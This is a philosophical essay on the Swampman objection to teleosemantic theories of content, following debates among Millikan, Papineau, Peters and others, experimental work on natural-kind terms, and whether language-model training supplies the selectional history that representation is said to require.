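There must have been a creature like C1 for every new type of representation, so these cases are not rare. They matter because David Papineau, another defender of historical accounts, had conceded that actual Swampmen would be evidence against the theory. The gradualness of evolution doesn't undermine the argument, since Peters needs only a very small difference between the last state that represents nothing and the first that represents something.

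One way to resist is to find a history for the new state. An older mechanism may have produced it and given it a derived function, or it may be a slight variant of something that selection had already favoured. Richmond complains that opponents can dispute every realistic case in this way, and prefers the Swampman example because Swampman has no history to find.

Millikan can also accept that C1's state is not yet about snakes without doing much damage to her theory. C1 is a primitive animal with one new reaction, so it isn't shocking to say that the reaction came to be about something only once it had proved useful. Swampman was so troubling because he talks, plans and seems to write philosophy. By replacing him with a real animal, Peters avoids the charge that the example is fictional but loses most of the intuition that made the original objection persuasive.

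Peters also cites a puzzle from Graham Macdonald. If C1's state doesn't represent anything, then representing snakes can't be what helped C1, and it is hard to see how selection could have favoured representation. The answer is that selection favoured fleeing when snakes were near, and the state counts as representing snakes because selection favoured it for causing that behaviour. But then being a representation adds nothing to what the state can do. Peters thinks this is unacceptable for consciousness. If C1 feels nothing but its offspring have feelings, and they all act alike, then feelings make no difference to behaviour, yet pain surely makes people pull their hands away from hot plates.

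This is a strong argument against combining Dretske's or Tye's theory of consciousness with a historical theory of content, but it is weaker against Millikan's view of belief. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery will buy the same groceries, and nobody concludes that all banknotes are forgeries or that their origin is irrelevant to what they are. However, shopkeepers respond to the paper and ink in front of them, and in the same way the present state of Davidson's brain moves his hand. Anyone who follows Millikan therefore has to accept that history explains why creatures with such states exist, but not why a given state moves the hand.

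### One subject, two laboratories

Philosophers still write about Swampman, though many think Millikan answered the example long ago. Richmond cites six papers published between 2014 and 2021, including Peters's and one by Sebastián. He proposes that philosophers stop using Swampman as an example of a believer. He agrees with Millikan that nobody can show that Swampman has beliefs, and so Swampman can't serve as a counterexample. But philosophers can also use an imaginary case to test what an explanation depends on.

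Richmond draws an analogy with a physics student who has read that quantum mechanics involves observers and concludes that the theory requires consciousness. A teacher might ask the student to imagine a universe without conscious beings, in which a physics laboratory pops into existence and a standard experiment runs in it. The usual explanations would work there as well as they do here, so they can't depend on consciousness. It doesn't matter that such a universe is fantastic. Biologists reason in the same way when they show a toad a piece of cardboard. The cardboard isn't prey, but when the toad snaps at it, they learn which features of real prey the toad responds to.

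Richmond then removes history from psychology to see whether anything stops working:

1. Swampman takes a shower and puts on clean clothes. He goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson goes to another. Neither laboratory knows which of the two it has.
2. Both laboratories use questionnaires, reaction times, eye tracking and brain scans to study how their subject remembers things and finds his way about.
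3. Both explain what they find by attributing representations to him.
4. The two sets of explanations predict behaviour equally well and are equally useful to doctors.
5. So the success of explanations of this kind doesn't depend on the subject's selectional history.
6. If the role of representation in scientific explanation should decide how scientists define it, they should not define it by history.

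This argument is a more serious challenge to Millikan than the original one, because it uses her own standard. She said the dispute was more than verbal because science needs kinds with a history. Richmond asks which scientific explanation would fail without such kinds.

Millikan could say that psychology aims at reliable generalisations about people, and that these are reliable because people share a history. Richmond replies that cognitive science also aims at modelling and solving problems, and that kinds without a history may support generalisations too. If someone points out that Swampman will soon have learned a few things, Richmond replies that he can send Swampman to the laboratory before then.

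Richmond's comparison with experiments on the brain suggests another reply to him. When an animal still performs a task after surgeons remove part of its brain, the part may have been irrelevant, or another part may have taken over its work. Richmond finds nothing in Swampman's laboratory that could take the place of history, but the scientists' knowledge of humans could. They take Swampman for a human being, so they apply everything they know about human eyes and human memory, including what these are for. On Millikan's view, their assumption is false of Swampman and gives the right results only because he happens to match someone of whom it is true.

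But that reply doesn't save her conclusion. As with the ink marks and the streets of Stockholm, history gives the scientists a reason for their expectations, but the explanations succeed with Swampman because of how his brain works now.

Richmond limits his conclusion to representation as cognitive scientists use the notion, and leaves aside whether there is some deeper sort. He also says that cognitive scientists can describe what a subject does as a pattern of behaviour, without treating it as success in a sense that depends on selection. This works well for explaining how Swampman gets from the bedroom to the hall, but it is less clear that it covers mistakes. If each subject looks in a closet for an umbrella that isn't there, both laboratories will report a false belief, and Millikan will ask what makes Swampman's state false rather than merely unhelpful. The scientists can point out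 that he frowns, searches the shelves and goes to look in the car, but to answer her they would have to say which of his reactions, in which circumstances, show what the state was about.

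## Is belief a kind like water, or a role that anything can fill?

Arsenic, cyanide and snake venom have little chemistry in common, but each is a poison because of what a small dose does to the body. If lightning produced a new substance that killed people in the same way, it would be a poison too, whatever it consisted of and wherever it came from. A harmless powder may look like rat poison, but anything that does everything poison does is poison. Water is different, because XYZ looks and behaves like water without being water.

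Philosophers mark this difference with the terms "role" and "realizer". A role is a job, and a realizer is the state or stuff that does it. Water's role includes being clear, being drinkable and falling as rain. H2O fills this role on Earth, and XYZ fills it on Twin Earth. "Poison" names a role, whereas "water", if Putnam is right, names a realizer. Comparing Swampman with XYZ works only if "belief" is like "water". If it is like "poison", Swampman has beliefs, because his inner states do everything a believer's states do.

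"Clock" is harder to classify. Sundials, pendulum clocks and quartz watches share no mechanism, so the word doesn't name a kind of stuff, as "water" does. But a stopped clock is still a clock, so being a clock doesn't simply depend on the role a thing now fills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Fred Dretske, in which a freak storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota. The copy is exact except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the level of fuel. Dretske held that the gauge isn't broken, though we may be inclined to call it that, because it was never designed to show the level of fuel.

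If "belief" names a role, as "clock" does, a thing's history might be part of what it takes to fill that role. But a false belief still plays its full causal role, unlike a dead gauge. A prospector who takes pyrite for gold acts just as if there were gold in the pan. Someone who thinks "belief" names a role can therefore count the prospector's false belief as a belief without asking about its past.

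### An implant that formed overnight

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued in 1997 that people care about the role of belief, not its history. Papineau set out their argument and replied to it in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001).

Both sides agreed on what teleosemantics claims. An everyday phrase such as "believes that it is raining" is associated with the role of a state that usually arises when it rains and leads people who want to stay dry to pick up umbrellas. The phrase refers to whichever scientifically interesting state fills that role. Teleosemanticists then claim to have discovered that a state with a certain history of selection fills it, much as chemists discovered that H2O fills the role of water.

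Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson asked why the everyday notion of belief needs any help from selection. Defenders of teleosemantics often say that only selection can explain how a belief can be correct or incorrect, and which of its many possible causes it is about. Both gold and pyrite make the prospector think "gold", and something must explain why the thought doesn't mean "gold or pyrite". Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied that biological facts can't prescribe anything, and that ordinary people attach the right truth conditions to beliefs without knowing any biology.

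Papineau accepts both replies, although he sides with Millikan about history. He concedes more than he needs to on the second reply, because people can be good at recognising a thing without knowing its nature.

The argument about what people care about goes as follows, in Papineau's slightly simplified version:

1. Surgeons of the future use silicon implants to replace damaged parts of the brain in patients who can no longer form certain beliefs. The implant restores the whole role of the missing beliefs.
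2. It would be absurd for a patient to complain that the implant had the wrong evolutionary history.
3. A teleosemanticist may answer that the implant does have a history of sorts, because technicians designed it and their intentions have histories.
4. So suppose that a perfect replica of the implant forms overnight in the laboratory, by a fluke, out of passing molecules. The surgeon uses it by mistake.
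5. If the story came out, the patient would still have nothing to complain about.
6. So people care about what these states do and not about where they came from, which is odd if belief is at bottom a matter of history.

The patient resembles Swampman, but the patient's decision-making systems evolved in the ordinary way. On Millikan's account, what a state is about depends heavily on the systems that use it, so a defender could try to argue that the implant's states get some content from those systems. But that would not explain why the patient has no reason to care whether the argument works.

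### Eating swamp people and drinking XYZ

For years Papineau gave the usual reply to Swampman, that a good enough theory may overrule intuitions. Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student at King's College London, led him to abandon it by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat swamp people, as it would seem to be if they have no minds.

Papineau first answered that swamp people might be conscious even if they had no beliefs, and that this would be reason enough to leave them alone. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people, vegetarians aside, think cows are conscious but still find it acceptable to kill them painlessly for meat. On this common view, killing is clearly wrong only when the victim can make plans, form relationships and take up projects. Swamp people without beliefs or desires could do none of this, so killing them painlessly would be no more clearly wrong than killing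 cows.

Papineau agrees that eating them would be wrong, but he now denies that this counts against teleosemantics. He imagines a traveller dying of thirst in an alien desert who finds a pool of clear, drinkable XYZ. The traveller would drink it even though it isn't H2O, but nobody would conclude from this that water isn't H2O. Thirsty people care about the role that H2O fills in the actual world. Similarly, he says, moral concern depends on what fills the roles of belief and desire. States with a history of selection fill those roles in the actual world, but in a world where other states filled them, people would care about those other states instead.

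This answers Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, because caring about a role doesn't show that the word in question names that role. But it also makes Swampman's lack of beliefs matter much less. The traveller can say, "This isn't water, but it will do." Similarly, we could say that Swampman has no plans, but has something that makes it just as wrong to kill him. Fool's gold is then a misleading comparison, because someone who pays for gold and gets pyrite has lost something, while it is hard to say what Swampman's friends would be missing.

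### Three readings of "water"

Papineau distinguishes what fills a role from what a word refers to. H2O fills the role of water in the actual world, but this doesn't settle what "water" refers to when people talk about situations that never happened, and he describes three possibilities.

On the rigid reading, which is Kripke's, the word "water" always refers to the stuff that fills the role in the actual world, even when people are discussing a world where something else fills it. On the flaccid reading, it refers to whatever fills the role in the situation under discussion, as "the winner" refers to a different runner when people imagine the race going differently. On the role reading, to be water is just to be colourless, tasteless, drinkable and so on, and the word doesn't refer to a stuff at all.

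| Reading | What "water" refers to | Would XYZ be water in a world where it filled the lakes? | What "belief" refers to | Would swamp people have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | H2O, in talk of any world | No | States with the right history, in talk of any world | No |
| Flaccid | Whatever fills the role in the world under discussion | Yes | Whatever fills the role in the world under discussion | Yes, in a world where their states fill it |
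| Role | The role itself | Yes | The role itself | Yes |

The role reading is awkward for the English word "water". Jackson pointed out to Papineau that water flows and freezes, which a role can't do. Papineau agrees and says that a word like "wateriness" would be a better name for the role.

On the flaccid reading, it is clear whether swamp people have beliefs only if their world is full of them. Davidson imagines just one Swampman, in a world otherwise like ours, where nearly all the states that fill the role of belief have histories. In that world "belief" might still refer to states with histories, just as "water" would still refer to H2O on an Earth with one puddle of XYZ. Papineau doesn't discuss this difference, but it means that only the role reading plainly makes Davidson's Swampman a believer.

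In 2001 Papineau thought that teleosemantics didn't need to choose between treating belief as a kind and treating it as a role. Chemists who have found out what fills the role of water can stand by their result even if philosophers disagree about the word "water", and he thought the same was true of belief. The core of the theory, he said, is that states with a history of selection fill the roles of belief and desire in the actual world. He thought the theory was easier to defend if "belief" is not rigid, since its defenders could then grant beliefs to imaginary swamp people.

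That saves the theory by giving up its most famous consequence, Millikan's claim that her accidental double would have no beliefs, which requires "belief" to refer rigidly. Someone could accept teleosemantics as Papineau described it in 2001 and still hold that anything with all the internal and external marks of belief has beliefs. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson made a similar complaint in 2002. As Papineau reports in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), they replied that his version hardly differed from a familiar sort of functionalism, on which "belief" comes with a description of a causal role and refers to whichever brain states fit it.

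### What people call the liquid on Twin Earth

If the choice between the three readings depends on how people use words, it makes sense to ask them. Tobia, Newman and Knobe did this for water, gold and tigers in *Water is and is not H2O*. To avoid slanting the stories towards their own hypothesis, they borrowed the wording of the lookalike cases from Corcoran, a researcher who had written them for a different purpose.

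In the first experiment, 600 people recruited online each read one story. Some read about a lookalike, such as a liquid that looked and tasted just like water but had a different make-up. Others read about something that differed in both appearance and make-up. They then chose one of three statements: that the liquid was water, that it was not, or that it was water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, "not truly water at all". The table gives the percentages for the 391 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

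| | Both, in different senses | Simply is | Simply is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid that seems like water | 54 | 21 | 25 |
| Metal that seems like gold | 68 | 6 | 26 |
| Animal that seems like a tiger | 42 | 21 | 37 |
| Liquid unlike water in appearance too | 15 | 4 | 81 |
| Metal unlike gold in appearance too | 19 | 11 | 69 |
| Animal unlike a tiger in appearance too | 25 | 0 | 75 |

Only a quarter of the people who read Putnam's example agreed with him that the liquid is not water, and slightly fewer agreed with Searle that it simply is water. Appearance also made a large difference to people's judgments, which it should not have if they judged by hidden make-up alone.

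In a further experiment, 182 people rated two statements separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read about lookalikes gave an average of 4.73 to the statement that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.39 to the statement that there is a sense in which it truly doesn't. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4. For things that also looked different, the averages were 2.92 and 5.48.

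The setting also affected the answers. In a study of another 456 people, Tobia and colleagues told some that a university had to give its science students water for a practical test, and others that a town required residents to get approval before making pools of water at home. They used similar stories for gold and tigers. People were more willing to say that the lookalike belonged to the kind when the story involved a town rule than when it involved a science test, although the setting accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in their ratings. A story about genetically modified salmon produced the same pattern among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale, so carelessness or lack of education is not a good explanation.

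There are reasons to be careful with these results. People who can't decide may just like a compromise. The researchers suggest a check they had not run: asking about a man who is five feet eleven. If people also say that he is tall in one sense and not in another, the compromise may only be their way of describing a borderline case. Readers of the stories about gold, tigers and salmon were also told that the difference was "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification", which invites them to think of two ways of classifying. Some people may have meant that XYZ is water only loosely speaking. The researchers doubt this, because people say much the same about a woman who looks after her children only to keep up appearances, and they mean literally that she is a mother in one sense.

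Nobody in these experiments judged whether Swampman has beliefs. If "belief" works the way "water" seems to, most people would say that he has beliefs in one sense but not in another, which is neither Millikan's answer nor the functionalist's. Millikan could reply that she is not describing how people use the word. But she also says that her double's marks of purpose would *fool* people, which requires them to be mistaken. Someone who takes pyrite for gold is mistaken in every sense of "gold", but someone who fills a pool with XYZ and calls it water may be right in an ordinary sense of "water". Someone who says that Swampman wants the salt may likewise be right in an ordinary sense of "wants".

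### The liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth

Peter Schulte raised a different problem in 2020, which Papineau sets out in his later paper. It doesn't depend on what people care about or how they talk. Even if every state that fills the role of belief in the actual world also has a history of selection, it doesn't follow that this history is the nature of belief. Similarly, people had to investigate to find out that water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, just as they did to find out that it is H2O, but covering 71 per cent of the Earth is not what makes a liquid water.

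According to Schulte, the difference is that being H2O explains water's marks. For instance, water is liquid at room temperature because its molecules attract one another strongly enough, and how much of the planet it covers has no effect on this. He concludes that a property can be the nature of a kind only if it explains the features by which people recognise the kind.

History seems to fail this test. A man who believes it is raining picks up his umbrella because of the present state of his brain. Swampman would pick up the umbrella too, so the explanation should be something he and the man share, and they don't share a history of selection.

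Papineau had come close to admitting this himself. In 2001 he wrote that classifying states by their history does not pick out properties with causal power. He argued that history is still worth knowing, and gave the example of a bicycle that someone now uses as a spinning wheel. A person who knows only that it spins cotton can learn a lot from hearing that it started out as a bicycle, because this explains the quirks that make it a poor spinning wheel. But Papineau added that someone who already knew everything about its causal powers would learn nothing more about them from its past. The example therefore shows that history is good evidence of how a thing works, as it was for the map of Stockholm, but not that history is the thing's nature.

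Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, connects this worry with what several writers call the phylogeny fallacy, the error of using evolution to explain how something works now. Rama argues that a theory of this sort also has to specify which present properties make a system intentional.

Schulte offered teleosemanticists the reply that the everyday role of belief may include more than causes and effects. People also think that someone who judges falsely has fallen short of a standard, and a history of selection could explain that part of the role. Swampman would then fill only some of the role, because he has no such history. In that respect he would be more like pyrite than XYZ, except that no test would reveal what he lacked.

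Papineau has some sympathy with the proposal but thinks it fails, whichever sort of standard Schulte means. If the standard is one that gives people a reason to act, evolution can't explain it. Human knuckles may have evolved for hitting, but that is no reason to hit anyone. If it is a bare convention, like the rule in some circles against wearing socks with sandals, then any theory that separates true beliefs from false ones can supply it, whether or not the theory is historical. A standard could also come from design, as when one is supposed to hold a tennis racquet by the handle. Selection would explain a standard of that kind, but opponents of historical theories deny that ordinary people think of beliefs as designed, so Papineau can't assume this when arguing against them.

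Success semantics, which Papineau traces to Frank Ramsey, is one theory that does not rely on history. On this theory, a belief is true in circumstances where the actions it prompts would satisfy the person's desires. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the closet is true if acting on it gets the umbrella. A desire is for whatever typically results from it and ends it. Nanay's *Teleosemantics without Etiology* offers another theory that does not rely on history, based on forward-looking functions.

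Papineau may be too generous to these rivals. Nothing that typically results from the desire to square the circle is a squared circle, so success semantics needs a further account of what that desire is for. Millikan would say that "typically" raises all her questions about normal conditions again. If she is right, a theory that leaves out history doesn't automatically provide even a thin standard of correctness, and Schulte's proposal looks better than Papineau allows.

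### Swallows, bats and dragonflies

Papineau replies that a kind's nature has to explain why the marks go together across the kind, so that a thing with some of them generally has the rest. He thinks Schulte is wrong to require it to explain why each member has the marks.

Water's density and electrical conductivity regularly occur together, as do a horse's mane and hooves, though in each pair neither feature causes the other. Features that go together in this way should have a common cause, and Papineau identifies the nature of a kind with that cause. For water, the cause is something inside every sample, but for other kinds it is in the past. Copies of *Moby Dick* have the same words because they all derive from one original, and tigers are alike because of shared descent.

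Michael Devitt has argued that the nature of tigers is inside them, in their genes. Papineau answers that genes explain how each tiger comes to have its features, but different genes produce different features, so we still need to explain why the same genes occur together in one tiger after another. He attributes this to the tigers' shared descent.

Papineau models belief on a looser kind. Swallows, swifts, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all catch insects in flight. They have acute senses, can swoop, and have large beaks or mouths. Each lineage acquired these features separately, because they helped it catch flying insects, rather than inheriting them from a common ancestor that hunted this way. He concludes that something is an "aerial insectivore" because selective pressures of this sort have shaped it.

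He thinks that systems of representation form a kind in the same way, and lists five features that they tend to share:

1. One part of the system produces inner states that match circumstances outside, and another part responds to those states with behaviour that suits the circumstances.
2. The system has a range of such states for a range of circumstances. A frog has different ones for insects in different directions and at different distances.
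3. It can recognise the same thing in varying conditions, as a monkey can recognise a leopard from several angles, in poor light or half hidden.
4. It works in stages. Vision in primates first registers edges and distances, and uses these to arrive at solid shapes.
5. Conditioning adjusts it. The animal learns new signs of the same thing, and learns which responses pay.

A system with any one of the marks of intentionality will usually have the others. Yet animals have evolved such systems many times, and sophisticated eyes alone have evolved separately in dozens of lineages. Papineau argues that the systems belong together because natural selection shaped each of them to fit behaviour to circumstances, so this history is the nature of representation.

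With this argument he gave up his neutral position of 2001. He now thinks it was a mistake to ask which realizer fills the role of belief, because a brain state is only the vehicle of a belief. On his view, believing something means having a vehicle that stands in the right relation to a truth condition, and selection supplies that relation. Since he takes "belief" to be a rigid name for this kind, he concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

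Papineau has a good answer to the general principle that Schulte relied on. People recognise tigers by their present features, but common descent is a plausible candidate for what makes them tigers. So a kind may have a historical nature even though people recognise it by its present features. But Papineau hasn't shown that belief is a kind of this sort.

The comparison with water holds only in part. Being H2O explains both why the marks of water go together and why each sample behaves as it does. History explains why the features of representation go together in nature, but not why a particular frog's tongue shoots out to the left. Swampman has all five features by coincidence, so nobody could have predicted them from knowing about other creatures. That is a reason to exclude him from what Millikan calls a real kind, a group whose members are alike for a shared reason, but he still has the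 features.

The aerial insectivores are a problem for Papineau. Suppose the lightning in the swamp also produced an exact copy of a swallow, which spent the summer catching flies over the water. A biologist studying what eats the flies would count it as an aerial insectivore without asking about its parents, because the term describes what an animal eats and where it catches its food. Selection explains why aerial insectivores are so numerous and so alike, but it does not seem to be what makes this bird one of them. If representation is the same sort of kind, Swampman represents things.

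Papineau could reply that biologists need a term for the group that selection produced, whatever they would say about the swamp swallow. They may well need one, but he would still have to show that "belief" is that term. His remark that names are rigid helps only if "belief" names the group rather than describing what its members do. His five features also belong to a frog's vision as much as to human thought, so they don't show what is special about belief. Even *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, which calls the argument from water fundamentally correct, does not rely on it alone.

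### Possible cases and actual cases

Papineau takes different views of Swampman in his two papers, but in both he holds that it matters a great deal that Swampman is imaginary. XYZ is no problem for chemistry because it doesn't exist. If the Earth's lakes had held plenty of XYZ as well as H2O, chemists could not have discovered that water is H2O, because the samples would not have shared that make-up. In the same way, Papineau wrote in 2001, a merely possible Swampman is no threat to teleosemantics, but if there were plenty of actual swamp people, the theory would be false, because the roles of belief and desire would not have picked out states with a history of selection.

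A few actual exceptions would be tolerable with enough justification. Papineau's example is heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces some of the ordinary kind. Scientists might decide that people had been wrong to call it water. But that would change what people say about real things, so the scientists would need to gain enough in simplicity or unity to justify it.

Even the case of water is disputed. Joseph LaPorte imagined a planet called Deuterium Earth, whose ocean consists of deuterium oxide, and argued against Putnam that nobody discovered that water is H2O. Massimi's *Dwatery ocean* (2012) raises a difficulty for that account. If LaPorte is right, chemists partly decided what "water" would cover, and teleosemanticists who say they have discovered the nature of belief may also be deciding what "belief" will cover.

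Peters used this concession against Papineau by pointing to the first animal with each new kind of inner state. But each is a single animal, while its descendants with the same state may number in the millions, so Papineau could treat the first animals as he treats heavy water. An inner state that merely makes an animal run from snakes also fills very little of the role of belief, which includes interacting with desires and other beliefs. A stronger counterexample would be many actual things that filled the whole role without the right history.

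Millikan may not accept that even a world full of swamp people would refute her. She compares the marks of purpose to litmus paper, and on that view such a world would only make the marks unreliable. But chemists can say what acidity is without relying on litmus, whereas nobody has found the nature of belief except by starting from the things that fill its role and asking what they have in common. If many of those things turned out to have no history of selection, much of the case for a historical nature would be gone. Papineau's concession is more reasonable, and it lets evidence count against the theory in a way that Millikan's comparison does not.

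He doesn't say what would happen if the exceptions arrived late. If XYZ began to fall as rain next year, it would not match the samples from which people learned the word "water", so by Putnam's account it would not be water. Yet after drinking it for a few generations, people might well speak of two kinds of water, as Putnam thought they would have done if both liquids had always been common. If something filled the role of belief without a history of selection, we would likewise have to decide whether it was a second kind of belief or not belief at all. We may already face that choice with AI systems, unless their training counts as such a history.

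## Does training give an AI system the history that Millikan requires?

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Engineers designed it, and long training on text that people wrote shaped its inner workings. Swampman formed by accident and has no past, so an argument about him doesn't show that a language model lacks beliefs. The question is whether the model's past is the kind Millikan requires.

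A language model could get proper functions from three sources, and each supports a different conclusion about the model. The people who build and use it want it to do certain things, the words it prints already have functions in English or Chinese, and training may give functions to its internal states.

### What builders and users want

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model gets its proper function directly from its designers, who intended it to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions.

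One difficulty is that designers write the training procedure but don't know what most parts of the resulting network do. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Hurshman concluded from this that the parts have no functions based on anyone's intentions. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. No Roman could have had these plates in mind, but on this view forming them was still the minerals' function, because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted. Similarly, if part of a network helps a chatbot answer factual questions by carrying information about grapefruits, then carrying that information is that part's function, whatever the training was for.

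This proposal suits researchers who look inside networks, since they mostly want to know how the parts contribute to present uses. But it faces Cummins's problem with the heart that can't pump, because a part that never makes its contribution can't count as broken. The proposal works better for a part that usually makes its contribution and occasionally fails.

Having functions of this sort also does little to show whether the model itself believes anything. A watch can be wrong about the time because people made it to show the time, but nobody thinks it believes that it is noon. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, distinguishes codes and computer languages, which represent things because conscious designers built them to, from "original" representation, which he says needs natural selection as a "blind" designer. Millikan is less troubled by functions that come from people, but even for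 her, having a function is not enough for having beliefs, since a screwdriver has a function and no beliefs.

### The words a model prints

On Millikan's account, words that people copy from one another have functions too, and a model prints "Paris" because of how people have used that word. The sentence "Paris is in Spain" can therefore be false even if the model believes nothing, just as a timetable can be false.

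Emily Bender and Alexander Koller invented a case that seems to show the opposite. In a slightly changed version by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, two castaways on neighbouring islands message each other by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Many people feel that its messages mean nothing. On Millikan's account of words, the octopus's "coconut" still means coconut because it is a copy of the castaways' word, but this doesn't settle whether the octopus is thinking about coconuts.

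Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even the words a language model produces have no meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models can't plausibly have. Millikan can resist this, because she bases a word's meaning on the history of its use. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a different worry, that reference seems to amount to too little if it is only a historical link from a printed word back through the training data to a person and an object. The worry is reasonable if the aim is to show that the model thinks, since a photocopier also prints meaningful words even though nothing inside it is about anything.

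### How training changes a network

An argument that a model has beliefs needs functions for its inner states, and training is the most promising source of these. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers that control how strongly one part affects another. A large model has more than 10^11 of them, and they start out random. The main stage of training goes roughly as follows:

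1. A computer gives the network the beginning of a passage, such as "The cat sat on the".
2. The network turns each word into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, it revises each list in the light of the words before it. It ends with a probability for every word that might come next.
3. The computer checks which word really came next and calculates an error score, called the loss. If the network gave that word probability p, the loss is −ln p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.
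4. The computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, s → s − η∇L. Here s stands for all the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step.
5. It repeats this with other passages, an enormous number of times.

This stage is called pre-training. It produces a network that continues text well but converses poorly, so developers train it further. They have it imitate good replies to instructions. Then they collect pairs of replies to the same request and ask people which reply is more helpful, less harmful or more accurate. In one common method, a second network learns to predict these judgments, and developers adjust the language model so that its replies get higher predicted scores. Another method adjusts the model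 directly, making preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less probable.

When someone later uses the model, its weights normally stay fixed and only its activations change. Activations are the temporary patterns of activity that arise as the model processes a particular text.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Richard Lewontin's standard account of natural selection has three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Training seems to fail all three. There is one network, it has no offspring, and a computer calculates which changes will help rather than making them at random.

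Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training a form of artificial selection, because weights that reduce error tend to stay, much as traits that improve fitness do. Training lacks the randomness of natural selection, but they consider this irrelevant because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. But a clear goal isn't enough to make a process selection, since a sculptor carving marble has one too. Millikan's definition requires that a thing exist because of what earlier things of its sort did.

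*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) identifies the random starting weights as the source of the missing variation. These weights contain many patterns, and training strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. This account makes training look more like evolution, but a pattern in the finished network may not have been there at the start.

Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection requires neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes what he calls cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. He illustrates this with a single combination lock, which doesn't reproduce. It has 23 wheels of 26 letters and opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would expect to wait 26^23 seconds,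 or about 10^25 years. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the wait is at most about 23 × 26 seconds, or ten minutes.

Arthur thinks networks in training have the history Millikan requires, because training changes bad settings more than good ones, so the good ones last. He replies to the objection that these changes aren't random by arguing that animal breeding meets Lewontin's conditions even though breeders also steer variation.

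This explains how training can produce something complex and well fitted to its task, but it doesn't show that training confers purposes. Arthur's conditions also cover an imaginary planet whose black and white daisies keep its temperature steady by changing how much sunlight it reflects. Few people would say that the planet's reflectivity is *for* keeping it cool.

A better test is Millikan's definition of proper function, which doesn't mention populations or randomness. She already grants functions to behaviour that an animal learns by trial and error, and training on people's preferences is much like that. The model produces varied replies, partly at random. People favour some of them, and the model becomes more likely to produce replies of that sort and the inner states that led to them.

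Pre-training fits Millikan's requirement less well. The computer calculates which change would have helped and makes it, instead of trying out variants and keeping those that succeed. A new state may therefore exist at first because of a calculation and not because of any past success. But training takes many steps, and later steps tend to reverse changes that make predictions worse, so most of what remains at the end is there because of what it did during training.

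Under Millikan's definition, a network's inner states could also have derived functions, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does, even if training isn't selection in any sense. A training program resembles the mechanism in the chameleon's skin. People keep copying and using such programs because they produce networks that predict well, and the programs do this by producing useful inner states.

So the dispute over the word "selection" matters less to Millikan than to Papineau, who wants a blind designer. Even he might accept training, because it seems to be blind in the way that matters. Engineers choose the goal and the procedure, but nobody chooses the inner states that achieve the goal, and usually nobody knows which ones do.

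### Predicting, pleasing or tracking

If training does give an AI system's inner states functions, we still have to work out what those functions are. A state's function might be to predict the next word, to please a rater, or to keep track of something in the world. Only the last would make the state about the world in the way a belief is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states do have functions of this last sort. They start from Stevan Harnad's puzzle about someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary and only gets from one unknown symbol to another. A language model seems to have the same problem with its lists of numbers. On their view, a state avoids this problem if it carries information about something in the world and has the function of doing so.

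Language models meet the first requirement indirectly, because the text they learn from was written by people who dealt with the world. Indirect contact can be enough, since most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states and outputs can mean something without anyone to interpret them, not that language models understand anything or have mental states.

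Goldstein and Levinstein's best example from pre-training is Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without describing the board or the rules, and it learned to suggest mostly legal moves. They then built a separate program that examined only the network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein report that this program classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues later changed the network's state for a square from "yours" to "mine", and its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

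In Millikan's terms, the state for square D3 works like this:

- The producer is the earlier part of the network, which turns the list of moves into a state that varies with what is on D3.
- The consumer is the later part, which uses that state to work out which moves are legal.
- The condition of success is that D3 really is as the state has it. In training, the later part got the legal moves right because this condition held.

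If the state is "yours" when D3 is empty, it is false.

Papineau's 2016 account of *specific* functions suggests how the state could be for tracking D3 even though training rewarded only predicting the next move. The heart and lungs both help an animal to survive, but the heart's specific function is to pump. Similarly, every part of Othello-GPT helps to predict moves, and this state's specific contribution is to keep track of D3. On this account, tracking the board was useful because it helped to predict moves, so the two functions don't compete.

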